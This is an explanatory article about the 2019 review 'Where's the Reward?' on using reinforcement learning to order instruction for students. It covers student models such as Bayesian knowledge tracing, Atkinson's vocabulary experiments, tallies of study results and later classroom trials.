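# "Where's the Reward?": the 2019 review of reinforcement learning for ordering instruction

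## What did the review ask, and how can reinforcement learning choose what to teach next?

*Where's the Reward?* is a 2019 review of experiments in which a computer decides what a student should do next, such as which problem to try, which worked example to read or which flashcard to turn over. Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill wrote it for the *International Journal of Artificial Intelligence in Education*. Ordering such activities is called instructional sequencing. Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to do it with reinforcement learning (RL), which uses data to learn a rule for choosing actions that bring high total reward over time. The review asks whether RL helps students learn, compared with other ways of ordering the same material, and where it helps most.

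"Where's the Reward?" found that reinforcement learning helped in over half of the studies, though success depended a good deal on the material being ordered. It worked well for foreign vocabulary but not for topics that build on one another, as in school mathematics. The reviewers asked the question partly because two experiments with their own fractions tutor had found no significant difference between the sequences they tried.

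A policy is a rule for choosing the next activity based on the information about a student so far. Doroudi and colleagues call a policy "RL-induced" if someone obtained it by optimisation from student data, even if that person never used the words reinforcement learning. Experiments compare an RL-induced policy with a baseline policy, such as random order or an expert's fixed order.

### Teaching as a Markov decision process

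RL is based on the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts, (S, A, T, R, H). S is a set of states and A is a set of actions. T gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. R gives the reward for taking an action in a state, and H, the horizon, is the number of steps. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action.

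In *Ingredients for a Theory of Instruction*, the psychologist Richard Atkinson (1972) argued that deriving the best way to teach requires four things: a model of the learning process, a list of the allowed instructional actions, a statement of the objectives, and a scale that assigns costs to the actions and payoffs to the objectives. These give the letters a meaning in the classroom. The model of learning supplies S and T, which are what a student may know and how each activity changes it. The allowed actions are A. The objectives and scale together make up R, for instance a point for every skill learned, minus something for the minutes spent. Atkinson didn't list H separately, but every lesson has one, and his own vocabulary experiment stopped after 336 trials.

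He particularly stressed the list of actions. A designer of reading exercises might ask only how to divide the time between phonics and whole-word recognition, or might also ask what order the two kinds of exercise should come in. These are different optimisation problems with different solutions, even though the children and the goal are the same.

If all five parts are available, we can compute the best policy. We need RL proper when some are missing, usually because nobody knows the transition probabilities, T. Model-based methods estimate T, and the rewards if necessary, from student records and then compute a policy from the estimated model. Model-free methods learn a policy directly from the data, without modeling the student. Most of the studies in the review are model-based.

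Researchers also choose when the learning happens. In offline RL, they derive a policy from past students' records and then use it. In online RL, the policy keeps changing as new students work through the material. Online RL can produce a good policy sooner, but researchers must choose their algorithm before they have any data. The program must also alternate between trying activities of uncertain value, which might turn out to be better (exploration), and using the best ones so far (exploitation). Few of the studies addressed that trade-off.

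### From right answers to hidden knowledge

Doroudi and colleagues explain the approach with three models of a student, each fixing a flaw in the one before. In the simplest, each skill is in a "correct" or "incorrect" state, depending on whether the student answered the last question on it correctly. The reward is +1 when a skill moves from incorrect to correct, −1 when it moves back, and 0 otherwise. This model can be fitted just by counting. If past students practised a skill 200 times from the incorrect state and answered correctly 60 times, the estimated transition probability is 60/200, or 0.30. The best policy is simply to practise whichever skill in the incorrect state is most likely to become correct.

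This treats a student's answers as if they were the student's knowledge, but a student can guess, or reach the right answer by slightly wrong reasoning. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) allows for this by treating the true state as hidden and giving the program only signs of it that are right some of the time. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, borrows an analogy in which an ordinary MDP is like a frog jumping between lily pads, and a POMDP adds fog, so that the frog is no longer certain which pad it is on. The frog can still keep a running probability for each pad. Monahan sets out the standard result that these probabilities contain everything in the past that matters for the next decision, which turns the POMDP back into an ordinary MDP whose states are sets of probabilities. A policy then no longer fits in a table with one action per state,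 because it has to cover a continuum of states.

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), long a component of tutoring software, is a POMDP of this kind without the reward. It treats each skill as either learned or unlearned and describes it with four probabilities: that the student knows it at the outset, learns it at each practice opportunity, makes a lucky guess, or slips. In *Modeling Student Knowledge*, Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000) describe how their Cognitive Tutors used the model. The mathematics versions were then in about 150 American schools. The tutor estimated the probability that the student knew each small problem-solving rule, such as dividing both sides of an equation by the same number, and set problems until that probability had reached 0.95 for each rule in the section.

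The update has two steps, which Badrinath, Wang and Pardos (2021), in *pyBKT*, write out in full. Let p be the current probability that the student knows the skill, g the guess rate, s the slip rate and t the learning rate. Bayes' theorem first revises p in the light of the answer:

after a correct answer, p becomes p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

after an error, p becomes ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

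Then comes the chance that the student learned something from the exercise itself, which adds (1 − p)t to the revised p.

In an example with invented numbers, the starting probability that a student knows a skill is 0.40, the guess rate is 0.20, the slip rate is 0.10, the learning rate is 0.20 and the mastery threshold is 0.95. The student answers the first problem correctly. The probability that the student knows the skill and does not slip is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the probability that the student does not know it and guesses correctly is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. The revised estimate is therefore 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the learning step raises it to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.80. This is below 0.95, so the program sets another problem. A second correct answer raises the estimate to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.04), or about 0.947, and the learning step adds 0.053 × 0.20, or about 0.011. The estimate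 is now about 0.96, which is above the threshold, so practice stops.

If the student had got the first problem wrong, the estimate would have dropped to 0.26. The student would then have needed three correct answers in a row to finish, which would have raised the estimate to 0.69, 0.93 and then 0.99. A fixed rule can therefore still adapt the amount of practice to the student.

In practice, researchers estimate the four numbers from data. They can no longer just count, because they cannot see which state a student was in, so they use methods such as expectation maximisation, which alternates between guessing the hidden states and re-estimating the parameters. For a skill called "Polynomial Factors", in records from the ASSISTments mathematics platform, Badrinath and colleagues obtained a starting probability of 0.17, a learning rate of 0.13 and a guess rate of 0.26. The review did not count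 a BKT model as RL if somebody had set its parameters by hand, since nothing in it came from data.

### Atkinson's vocabulary model

Standard BKT assumes that students never forget a skill once they learn it. This may be tolerable within one algebra lesson, but not for a list of foreign words. Later versions often relax this assumption, and *StanBKT* (2026) includes a forgetting rate among its basic parameters. The last of the review's three models is older than BKT. Corbett and colleagues describe their own computation as a variation on one of Atkinson's.

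Atkinson (1972), in *Optimizing the Learning of a Second-Language Vocabulary*, wanted students to learn 84 German nouns in a two-hour session and still know them a week later. His model puts each word in one of three states: unknown, temporarily known or permanently known. Studying a word can move it from unknown to either known state, or from temporarily to permanently known. A mistake on another word can return a temporarily known word to unknown, but permanently known words stay known. In the model, a student translates a word correctly only if it is in one of the known states, and always does so then, so a correct answer during the session does not show whether the knowledge will last. Atkinson assumed that students would remember only the permanently known words a week later, so he tried to maximise the number of these by the end of the session.

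The true optimum would require considering every possible sequence of words and answers over all the remaining trials, which was too much even for a large computer. Atkinson used a myopic policy instead, one that looks a single step ahead. On each trial the computer worked out, for every word on the current list, the chance that studying it now would make it permanent. If a temporary word becomes permanent with probability a, and an unknown one with probability d, that chance is

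P(temporary) × a + P(unknown) × d

and the computer picked the word with the highest value. Looking one step ahead can be costly when an action pays off only later. Here there was some reason not to worry, since simulations had shown the shortcut to be close to optimal for a variety of similar models. For a simpler model, in which a student just knows an item or does not, Karush and Dear had even proved a myopic rule optimal, as Monahan recounts: present the item the student is least likely to know.

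Atkinson assigned 120 Stanford undergraduates, none of whom had studied German, to four groups of 30. On a test a week later, students who had seen the words in random order translated 38% of them, and students who had chosen their own words translated 58%. Students taught by the myopic policy translated 79% when the model had separate parameters for each word (420 numbers, estimated from a pilot study), but only 54% when it treated all words as equally hard. The comparison between the two myopic groups is perhaps the most instructive, because they had the same three states and decision rule and differed only in the detail of the fitted model. Even the more detailed model left out motivation, relationships between words, and differences in how quickly students learned.

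### Why the reward matters

In the same experiment, the ranking was reversed during the practice session. Students in the random-order group gave the most correct answers, because many of their trials were on words they already knew. Students under the best policy gave the fewest, because the computer kept choosing words they did not know. If Atkinson had used correct answers during practice as the reward, random order would have looked like the best of the four policies.

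BKT has the same sensitivity, though less obviously. Doroudi and colleagues note that stopping at 0.95 amounts to giving a reward of one each time the estimate for a skill passes that threshold, and that rewarding each skill the student has actually learned can lead to a very different policy. Using the invented numbers from before, suppose there is time for one more exercise and the student is at 0.80 on one skill and 0.40 on another, with the same guess, slip and learning rates for both. If the reward is for crossing 0.95, the exercise is better spent on the skill at 0.80, because a correct answer would raise it to 0.96, while the other skill could reach only 0.80. If the reward is for knowledge, the skill at 0.40 is the better choice, because practice raises the expected probability of knowing it by 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12, compared with 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 for the other skill.

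For a whole class, choosing the objective is also a moral decision. In *Ingredients for a Theory of Instruction*, Atkinson considered how a school could divide a fixed number of hours on a computer reading program among its first-graders. He predicted each child's end-of-year score after t hours with the formula α − β·exp(−γt), where α is the highest level the child could reach, α − β is the level without the program, and γ is the rate of progress. Using the same children and formula each time, he computed the best allocation for different objectives and compared each with giving every child equal time. Maximising the class average raised it by 15%, but the variance of the scores also grew by roughly 15% because the quick learners pulled ahead. Minimising the variance cut it by 12% but lowered the average. Atkinson preferred a compromise that maximised the average without letting the spread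 exceed what it would have been without the program. This raised the average by 8% and reduced variability by 6%. No school had tried any of these allocations, so the figures are predictions from the model.

### Three waves of research

Sequencing instruction was among the earliest uses of Markov decision processes. In 1960, Ronald Howard published one of the founding books on them and a two-page paper on teaching. "Machine-Aided Learning" proposed that computers could tailor the order of instruction to each student. Howard's doctoral student Richard Smallwood built such a system for his 1962 dissertation and tried it on real students, the earliest test of an RL-induced policy that Doroudi and colleagues know of. Smallwood was aiming for what is now called online RL, and he had preliminary evidence that the policy changed as data came in.

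Smallwood's student Edward Sondik then wrote his 1971 thesis on POMDPs, and he said in it that Smallwood's results on teaching strategies had prompted the work. Doroudi and colleagues describe the thesis as seemingly the first formal study of planning in POMDPs. This probably goes a little too far, because Monahan credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP model and says that Åström and Aoki formulated such problems in control theory in the 1960s. According to Monahan, Sondik was the first to deal with the computational difficulties. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, gave the problem its general form.

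Psychologists at Stanford were doing similar work. Groen and Atkinson (1966), in *Models for Optimizing the Learning Process*, restated a common form of instruction as a multistage decision process that included a mathematical model of learning. This work nearly stopped in the mid-1970s. Doroudi and colleagues do not claim to know why, but they note that Howard's group went back to other problems and that Atkinson left research for the National Science Foundation in 1975. Some of the late results were also discouraging. Wollmer (1975), in *Evaluation of a Markov-Decision Model for Instructional Sequence Optimization*, found his model unsuitable for cutting total time in the courses he tried because extra practice made little difference. Students with one success at each stage did about as well as students with two.

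Interest in the subject returned around 2000, in circumstances that "Where's the Reward?" likens to those of the 1960s. Intelligent tutoring systems had replaced teaching machines, RL had become its own field, and researchers in educational data mining were building statistical models of students much as the mathematical psychologists had. The review dates a third wave to the years just before 2019, when massive open online courses were the new medium, deep RL (which uses neural networks) was the new method, and neural networks were also used to model students. Over the three waves, the models drew less on psychology and more on data. Doroudi and colleagues expected many more researchers to arrive with bigger datasets and stronger algorithms, but doubted that these would be enough.

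## How often did reinforcement learning win, and in what kinds of teaching?

Doroudi and colleagues counted only controlled experiments on real students that compared policies for ordering instruction, with at least one policy RL-induced. Such a policy had to take account of a student's earlier responses, and either the policy or a statistical model of the student had to come from data. If researchers had fitted a model, their policy also had to optimise it at least roughly, though they did not have to specify the reward. The reviewers applied these criteria generously, accepting myopic policies like Atkinson's and related methods such as multi-armed bandits, which learn by trial which of several options gives the highest reward.

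The review left out studies that used RL for other purposes, such as generating hints, and experiments that varied more than the policy. In 1995, for example, Corbett and Anderson used BKT to decide how many remedial exercises each student should get, but their comparison group got none, so any advantage might have come from the extra practice.

The reviewers started with papers they knew, checked every paper those cited or were cited by, and repeated this for each paper they added. They used Google Scholar as of December 2018. This method suits a field in which psychologists, engineers and roboticists use different names for the same idea, but it misses any experiment with no citation link to the rest.

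The search found 34 qualifying papers containing 41 studies. At least 50 other papers had no test on students: 19 described policies learned from student records but never tried on students, at least 23 used only simulated data, and at least eight only proposed a method. At least 14 more involved real students but failed some other inclusion rule. One of these was Smallwood's 1962 dissertation, so the totals leave out the earliest trial the reviewers knew of.

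### The totals

The review counted a study as a win if at least one RL-induced policy did significantly better than every baseline on some outcome, usually a post-test score or the time taken to reach mastery. It found 21 wins. Four more studies found no significant difference overall but did find an aptitude-treatment interaction, meaning that the effect differed between groups of students, with lower performers benefiting. In another four, RL beat some baselines but not all. Ten found no significant difference, and in one the baseline won.

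These numbers sum to 40, but the review gives the total as 41 in one place and 36 in another. A later passage gives 24 as the number of studies with either a win or an interaction, although 21 and 4 make 25. The percentages in that passage imply 17 other studies, for a total of 41, so 41 is probably right. The 36 may be left over from an earlier draft. Doroudi's slides, also titled *Where's The Reward?*, cover an earlier version with only 27 studies, of which 14 were wins. Adding an eleventh null result would be the simplest way to reach 41, but the review's text does not show whether that is the right correction.

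"Over half" is correct with either total, since 21 is 58% of 36 and 51% of 41. But with 41 studies, one fewer win would bring the share below half. Two of the wins also seem to come from studies that were not designed to maximise learning, and excluding them leaves 19 wins out of 39. "About half" is therefore safer. *Proactive and Reactive Engagement of Artificial Intelligence Methods for Education* (2023) repeats the original wording that over half of the policies beat all their baselines. That is a fair summary of the total, but the results varied greatly depending on what the policy was ordering.

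| What the policy ordered | Wins | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs, such as vocabulary (14 studies) | 11 | 2 with no significant difference, 1 won by the baseline |
| Examples of a concept | 4 | Includes 2 mixed results |
| Topics that depend on one another | 0 | All mixed or no significant difference |
| Types of activity (10 studies) | 4 | 4 interactions, 2 others |
| Activities chosen for aims other than learning (2 studies) | 2 | None |

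The four wins for concept learning are what remains of the 21 after subtracting the other rows.

RL also won less often in classrooms. It won three of the 15 studies there, and four more showed an interaction. If the totals of 21 wins and 41 studies are right, it won 18 of the 26 studies outside classrooms.

### Vocabulary and other paired associates

In a paired-associate task, students learn a list of pairs, such as foreign words and their translations. They see a word, try to translate it and then see the answer. Researchers assume that the pairs are independent, so that learning the Spanish for "chair" neither helps nor hinders learning the Spanish for "table". All the experiments from the 1960s and 1970s in the review used paired-associate tasks.

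In Atkinson's experiment with German nouns, the best policy beat random order by 108%, and students who chose their own words beat random order by 53%. No other study in the review compared an RL-induced policy with students who had full control.

Other early experimenters used simpler models, such as the one-element model that Karush and Dear had studied, in which learning is all-or-nothing and there is no forgetting. If all words are equally hard, the best policy under this model is to present the word with the shortest current run of correct answers. Dear and colleagues tested the model in 1967 and Katsikopoulos and colleagues in 2001, and neither team found a significant difference from the baseline. In 1969 Laubsch compared two RL-induced policies with random order. The policy based on the one-element model was not significantly better than random order, but the other was. It used a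 model in which each presentation has some chance of cutting the probability of an error by a constant factor. With a factor of one half, an error probability of 0.8 would drop to 0.4 if the presentation took effect.

Later researchers had better models of memory. In 2008, Pavlik and Anderson extended ACT-R, a general theory of human cognition, and used it to schedule vocabulary practice. Their policy beat both a rule that learners might naturally follow with flashcards and a policy based on Atkinson's model. In 2014, Lindsey and colleagues combined theories of memory with a regression model that accounted for the difficulty of the material and the student's ability and study history. Their personalised policy did better than one that taught vocabulary in blocks and one that spaced the units out over time. Beating the spaced policy is stronger evidence than beating random order, because spacing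 is already a good way to learn vocabulary.

Reinforcement learning lost to a baseline in only one study in the review. In 2011 Mettler and colleagues found that their policy, which used students' response times to decide what to show next, beat a policy based on Atkinson's model. Both policies adapted to the student, but the reviewers classed Mettler's as the baseline because his team had not fitted their model to data. The result therefore counts against learning from data but not against adaptive teaching. The reviewers' distinction is also a little blurred, because they counted the best policy for the one-element model as RL-induced even though it needs no fitted numbers either.

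### Examples of a concept

In a concept learning task, students work out a category from examples that do or do not belong to it. If 3, 7 and 11 belong, a student may guess "odd numbers". Learning that 9 does not belong makes "prime numbers" more likely. The examples are related, but they all concern a single idea.

In a 2016 paper, Rafferty and colleagues used POMDPs to choose activities in several such tasks. They tried three models of the learner. In the simplest, the learner holds one guess at a time. When an example contradicts it, the learner switches to another concept that fits the example, favouring those that seemed likely at the start. The other models let the learner remember some earlier examples or weigh several concepts at once. In one task, the letters A to F stood for the numbers 1 to 6, and people had to work out which letter stood for which number from equations such as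 A + B = 5. The POMDP policies generally beat random order, but none beat the baselines on every task. A model that suits one task may therefore be wrong for another, even when both are small and artificial.

Two other teams chose tasks closer to ordinary education. In 2017, Whitehill and Movellan taught foreign words through pictures, with the policy choosing both the word and the image. In *Machine Beats Human at Sequencing Visuals for Perceptual-Fluency Practice* (2018), Sen and colleagues gave people practice at judging whether two different drawings showed the same molecule. They used a neural network to simulate the student and searched for the sequence after which the network made the fewest errors. Their sequence was fixed in advance, so its success is evidence that a computer can find a good order from data, but not that adapting the order to each student helps.

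### Topics that depend on one another

This group is closest to what most people mean by a curriculum. The policy has to decide when a student should move from the number line to another topic in fractions, what that topic should be, and whether a struggling student should return to an earlier one. Researchers therefore need to know how the skills depend on one another, which they either learn from an expert or infer from data. No RL-induced policy in these studies beat all the baselines.

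Green and colleagues came closest in 2011, in laboratory studies with university students. An expert specified which skills depended on which, so the model could treat the chance of learning a skill as depending on a few related skills instead of everything the student knew. This greatly reduced the number of probabilities to estimate. The resulting policies beat random order but did not beat a simple heuristic or sequences written by experts.

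Order still mattered in this material. Green's team also found that expert policies beat random ones, both when the program made every decision and when it offered students a choice of three activities. But RL did not find a better order than the experts already had. The reviewers' own fractions experiments also belong to this group. Their program chose from 155 activities, far more than in most of the successful studies.

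### Types of activity

Another approach is to fix the content and let the policy choose what the student does with it. The policy usually chooses between a worked example, which shows an expert's solution step by step, and a problem that the student has to solve with the tutor's support. Min Chi and colleagues ran several such experiments in a university course on discrete mathematics, where the tutoring program taught part of the course.

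In earlier work on physics, Chi's team used a policy to make the same kind of choice within a problem. At each step, it decided whether to tell the student the answer or ask for it, and whether to ask the student to justify it. For a 2010 experiment, the team derived a bad policy for comparison by minimising the reward instead of maximising it. Comparing the two policies can show whether such small decisions affect learning, but not that the good policy is better than ordinary tutoring.

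In this group, RL won in four of the ten studies and helped lower performers in four more. Most of the comparisons were with random choice. That is a defensible baseline here because worked examples and problems are both useful, but a sensible teacher would probably do better.

The review reports that the policy was significantly better for lower performers and that the researchers detected no significant difference for higher performers. Those two results are not enough to show that the groups responded differently. To show such an interaction, researchers need to test the difference between the two effects. Suppose the estimated benefit is 0.50 standard deviations for lower performers and 0.25 for higher performers, each with a standard error of 0.20. The first estimate is significant and the second is not, but the difference between them is 0.25 with a standard error of about 0.28, so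 it could easily be due to chance.

Still, similar patterns have turned up since. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) cites a 2019 experiment by Ausin and colleagues in which a logic tutor also chose between worked examples and problems, with different effects for high- and low-competency learners. In 2023 Abdelshiheed and colleagues optimised policies to encourage students to use metacognitive strategies, and found that the effect depended on how familiar students already were with the strategies.

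### Aims other than learning

Two teams used RL to optimise something other than how much or how fast students learned. In 2000, Beck, Woolf and Beal reduced the time students spent on each problem in a tutoring program. A policy can do this by choosing quicker problems, whether or not they teach anything. In 2014, Mandel and colleagues got students to complete more levels of an educational game. Both results show that RL can improve the measure it is trained on, but they give little evidence about whether students learned more.

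### What a count of significant results can show

Luck alone would not produce 21 wins. If the policies made no difference and each study ran one two-sided test at the usual 5% level, about one study in 40 would favour RL by chance. The actual odds vary, because a study with several RL-induced policies has more chances to win and one with several baselines has more ways to fail. A few of the wins may still be flukes, and in the slides Doroudi described one of the 14 successes as seemingly "lucky".

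The count doesn't measure how much students gained. The review reports that the wins and interactions often had a Cohen's d of at least 0.8. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and 0.8 is by convention a large effect. But small experiments can only produce significant results when the estimated effect is large. With 30 students in each group, as in Atkinson's experiment, the estimate has to be at least about half a standard deviation to be significant. Studies that overestimate the benefit by chance are more likely to reach significance, so the average estimated effect among the wins is probably too high.

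The null results are ambiguous for the same reason. In a later field experiment, *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), personalised sequencing raised exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations compared with a fixed sequence. A simple two-group experiment needs about 700 students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. With 30 per group, the chance is about 9%. Some of the ten studies with null results may therefore have missed small benefits that would be worthwhile across a school system.

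We also don't know how many failures went unpublished. One of the reviewers' two fractions experiments was first published in the review, and they admit they had doubted whether their null results would tell other researchers much. Other teams may have had the same doubts and not published. The reviewers also recorded only one outcome for each study, usually the one closest to what the policy was optimising, which may slightly overstate RL's success.

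A meta-analysis, which pools effect sizes instead of counting wins, would deal with some of this, but its average would be hard to interpret because the baselines ranged from expert curricula to policies designed to fail. The differences between the groups of studies are probably more informative than the overall score, even though each group is small and several experiments come from the same laboratory.

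In 2025 Riedmann, Schaper and Lugrin published a larger systematic review of RL in education, covering 89 manuscripts from 2000 to 2024. Unlike the 2019 count, it counts manuscripts rather than controlled comparisons, and it starts too late to include the vocabulary experiments of the 1960s and 1970s, including Atkinson's. More papers also may not mean many more tests on students. Riedmann, D'Eramo and Lugrin observe in *Real-World Testing Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Education* that most work on deep RL in education still relies on simulation, with little evaluation on real learners.

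## Why did it work for vocabulary and not for a mathematics curriculum?

Doroudi and colleagues give three main reasons why RL did better with vocabulary. Psychologists already had good theories of how people learn and forget words, a word list requires less data than a curriculum, and most of the students were beginners. The studies that favoured RL also tended to use weaker baselines, which makes RL's overall record look better than it is.

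### Theory

People remember material longer if they spread out their practice than if they do it all at once. Because of this spacing effect, a vocabulary program has a well-defined problem. It must decide when to teach new words and when to return to old ones that the student may be about to forget. Psychologists had already built models of forgetting, so researchers mainly had to fit the models' parameters.

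The relevant finding for worked examples and problems is the expertise-reversal effect, in which beginners learn more from studying the examples and more advanced students learn more from solving the problems themselves. This suggests which activities to offer and that their order will matter, but it isn't a model of the student.

The reviewers knew of no similar principle for topics that build on one another. A teacher knows that students should understand equivalent fractions before adding thirds to quarters, but that doesn't help them order a geometry course. Researchers have to work out the dependencies separately for each subject.

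The best evidence that theory matters comes from comparing the vocabulary experiments with one another, because they teach similar material. Policies that ignored forgetting did not significantly beat their baselines, while policies with better models of memory usually did. But theory can't be the whole explanation, because the experiments on types of activity used student models that came entirely from data, and RL still beat the baselines or helped lower performers in eight of the ten.

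### Data

Atkinson's best model needed only 420 numbers for 84 words, or five per word, because it treated each word separately. If every word could affect every other, the model would have to track combinations of word states. With three possible states per word, there are 3^84 combinations, or about 10^40. A mathematics course has fewer skills to track, but they affect one another. Even ten skills, each either learned or not, give 2^10 = 1,024 possible states, and researchers would have to estimate how each activity changes every one of them.

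The number of activities matters too. If a program chooses between a worked example and a problem ten times, there are 1,024 possible sequences. If it chooses ten activities from 155, the number in the reviewers' fractions tutor, there are more than 10^21. With a student model, the program doesn't need to try them all, but only if the model's assumptions about how skills are related are roughly right. This explanation fits the results well, because RL did best where the items were independent or there were only two or three choices.

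### Prior knowledge

Many vocabulary experimenters deliberately recruited people who did not know the language. Beginners have more room to improve, and they start from about the same place, so a policy based on past students is more likely to suit later ones. In a single laboratory session, the program is also the student's only source of the material. Children using a fractions tutor also have lessons and homework, which change what they know in ways the program can't detect.

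This could explain RL's weak record in classrooms, and why it sometimes helped only the lower performers there, who had the most left to learn. But the classroom and laboratory studies also differed in what they taught, so comparing them doesn't isolate this explanation. Even lower performers need to know enough to learn from the program at all.

### Baselines

RL succeeded more often in studies with weak baselines. It won or helped lower performers in 17 of the 23 studies (74%) that compared it only with random order or with other RL-induced policies that had no record of success. It did so in only seven of the 18 studies (39%) with at least one stronger baseline. If the studies were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

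This weakens the headline result that RL wins about half the time. A school needs to know whether RL is better than what it would otherwise use, and no school teaches mathematics topics in random order. The counting rule makes the problem worse. If Green's team had compared their policies only with random order, the review would have counted their study as a win instead of a mixed result.

Random order is a fairer baseline for vocabulary than for a mathematics course. If a program draws at random from 20 words, each word comes back after 20 trials on average, so students get spaced practice without anyone planning it. In mathematics, random order could put quadratic equations before negative numbers. Some vocabulary researchers also used stronger baselines, such as the spaced schedule that Lindsey's policy beat. The reviewers still wanted comparisons with the rules in ordinary flashcard software,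 such as the Leitner system, which shows a card less often as the student keeps getting it right.

### Why the explanations are hard to separate

The favourable conditions usually occurred together.

| What the policy ordered | Student model from psychology | Well-known principle about order | Size of the problem | Material new to students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Yes | Spacing effect | Independent items | Almost always |
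| Examples of a concept | Usually | None cited | One concept at a time | Yes |
| Types of activity | No | Expertise-reversal effect | Two or three choices | Often |
| Topics that depend on one another | No | None | Many linked skills | Rarely |

Vocabulary has every advantage, while curricula have almost none. The two groups in between suggest that RL can succeed without a psychological model, or without a well-known principle about order. But four groups are too few to show which advantage matters most, especially since the baselines also varied.

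### What the reviewers recommended

Doroudi and colleagues recommended using theory to narrow the problem before applying RL. Theory can limit the student models, activities and policies that researchers consider. For example, if worked examples should come before problems, RL only has to determine when to switch. In a lesson with ten activities, each a worked example or a problem, that leaves 11 possible sequences instead of 1,024. They also recommended stronger baselines, and checks before a trial that do not depend on a single student model.

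*Where's the Reward?* also suggests sharing control with students and teachers. A program could recommend several activities and let the student choose, or make the decision itself only when it is confident. It could also alert a teacher when a student keeps practising a skill without learning it, since more practice may not help. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, by Gurung, Gao and colleagues, reports that students at a middle school progressed faster after human tutors joined the software. However, a fixed test-score cutoff, not RL, determined which students the tutors approached first.

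### Later trials with a few choices

Bassen, Balaji and colleagues (2020) reported an early success with linked material in *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*. They offered Amazon employees a short linear algebra course with 12 activities covering three skills. An online RL program chose each activity and decided when to stop. Learners in the RL version improved more than those who followed an instructional designer's order through all 12 activities. They improved about as much as learners who chose their own activities, while doing fewer activities and dropping out less often. However, only 91 people enrolled in the designer's version and 66 in the self-directed one, compared with 1,830 in the RL version. RL also changed how much people studied, so the trial does not isolate the effect of order.

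In *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023) used RL to choose whether a program gave children learning about volume a hint, encouragement, a guiding question or a simple acknowledgement. In the first experiment, scores on an eight-point test rose by 0.85 for the 258 children with RL and by 0.43 for the 68 in the control group. Neither this difference nor the one in a second experiment with 35 children was significant. In both experiments, the children with the lowest initial scores benefited most, which fits the idea that RL helps where there is more to learn. But the control version had no story or adaptive help, so the benefit may not have come from RL.

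An experiment with 113 undergraduates using a logic tutor shows the baseline problem. *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Tithi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared deep RL with random choice and with a simpler rule. All three versions mixed ordinary problems with guided examples, which had missing steps to fill in, and examples with errors to find. The simpler rule used BKT to choose between the two kinds of example, giving guided ones to students who seemed to know less. Students averaged 72.5 on the final problems with deep RL, 72.3 with the BKT rule and 65.7 with random choice. Both adaptive methods beat random choice but did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment would have looked like a clear success for deep RL if random choice had been the only baseline.

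Even the gain over random choice is somewhat uncertain. The score combined accuracy, speed and proof length, and accuracy alone did not differ significantly between the groups. Each student contributed six scores, but the main regression accounted for differences between problems and not between students, so it probably overstates the significance. Tithi and colleagues directly tested whether the benefit depended on prior knowledge and found no significant interaction.

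### The Taipei trial

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* reports the largest of these tests in schools. Angel Chung and colleagues randomly assigned 1,047 students at ten Taipei high schools to two versions of a five-month Python course in 2025. Both versions had the same videos, problem bank and chatbot, and the same ten modules in the same order. Within each module, control students got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other students, an algorithm chose each problem's difficulty from four levels. Every student had to solve at least two problems at each of the three higher levels.

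Standard BKT would not have worked here. Students had to keep trying until they solved each problem, and they rarely succeeded the first time, so a record of right and wrong answers would have been nearly useless. Instead, a language model counted each student's serious attempts, ignoring resubmissions that only fixed a typo or the formatting. The algorithm used these counts to estimate E, the effort a student currently needs to solve a standard problem. In the student model, E falls after each problem:

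next E = c + (E − c) × exp(−τ(1.2 + a))

Here c is the effort the student will still need after mastering the module, τ is the student's learning speed, and a is the difficulty of the problem, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). Chung's team designed the formula by hand to match what they had seen in a pilot study.

This is a POMDP because the algorithm can't observe E, c or τ, so it starts with many possible sets of values taken from past students. After each problem, it gives more weight to the sets that best predicted the new student's number of attempts. It then simulates 50 possible futures of ten problems each for every difficulty level, and picks the level with the highest average reward.

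In the formula, harder problems always teach more, but the algorithm is rewarded for matching difficulty to the student's progress, so it does not simply assign the hardest ones. Let r be the fraction of the original gap between E and c that remains. The right level is easy while r is above 0.6, medium from 0.6 down to 0.4, hard from 0.4 down to 0.2, and very hard below 0.2. A perfect match earns 1 point, and each level of mismatch subtracts 0.25.

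In an example with invented learning speeds, a student with τ = 0.3 starts at r = 1. If the difficulty always matches, r falls to 0.70, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.10 over the first four problems. The student therefore gets two easy problems, one medium and one hard before the very hard ones. A student with τ = 0.1 gets five easy, two medium and two hard problems before the very hard ones. The fixed order in the team's simulations had nine easy problems, followed by two at each of the higher levels.

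This design is close to what "Where's the Reward?" had recommended. It has only four actions, and its reward is based on the educational theory that students learn best from work suited to their current ability. It then uses data to adjust the model to each student.

At the end of the course, students took a two-hour handwritten exam without any devices. The control group averaged about 32 points out of 100, and the adaptive group scored about 3.5 points higher, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.28, so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Chung and colleagues equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling, assuming that students normally improve by 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations a year. This comparison is rough because that rate may not apply to a programming exam.

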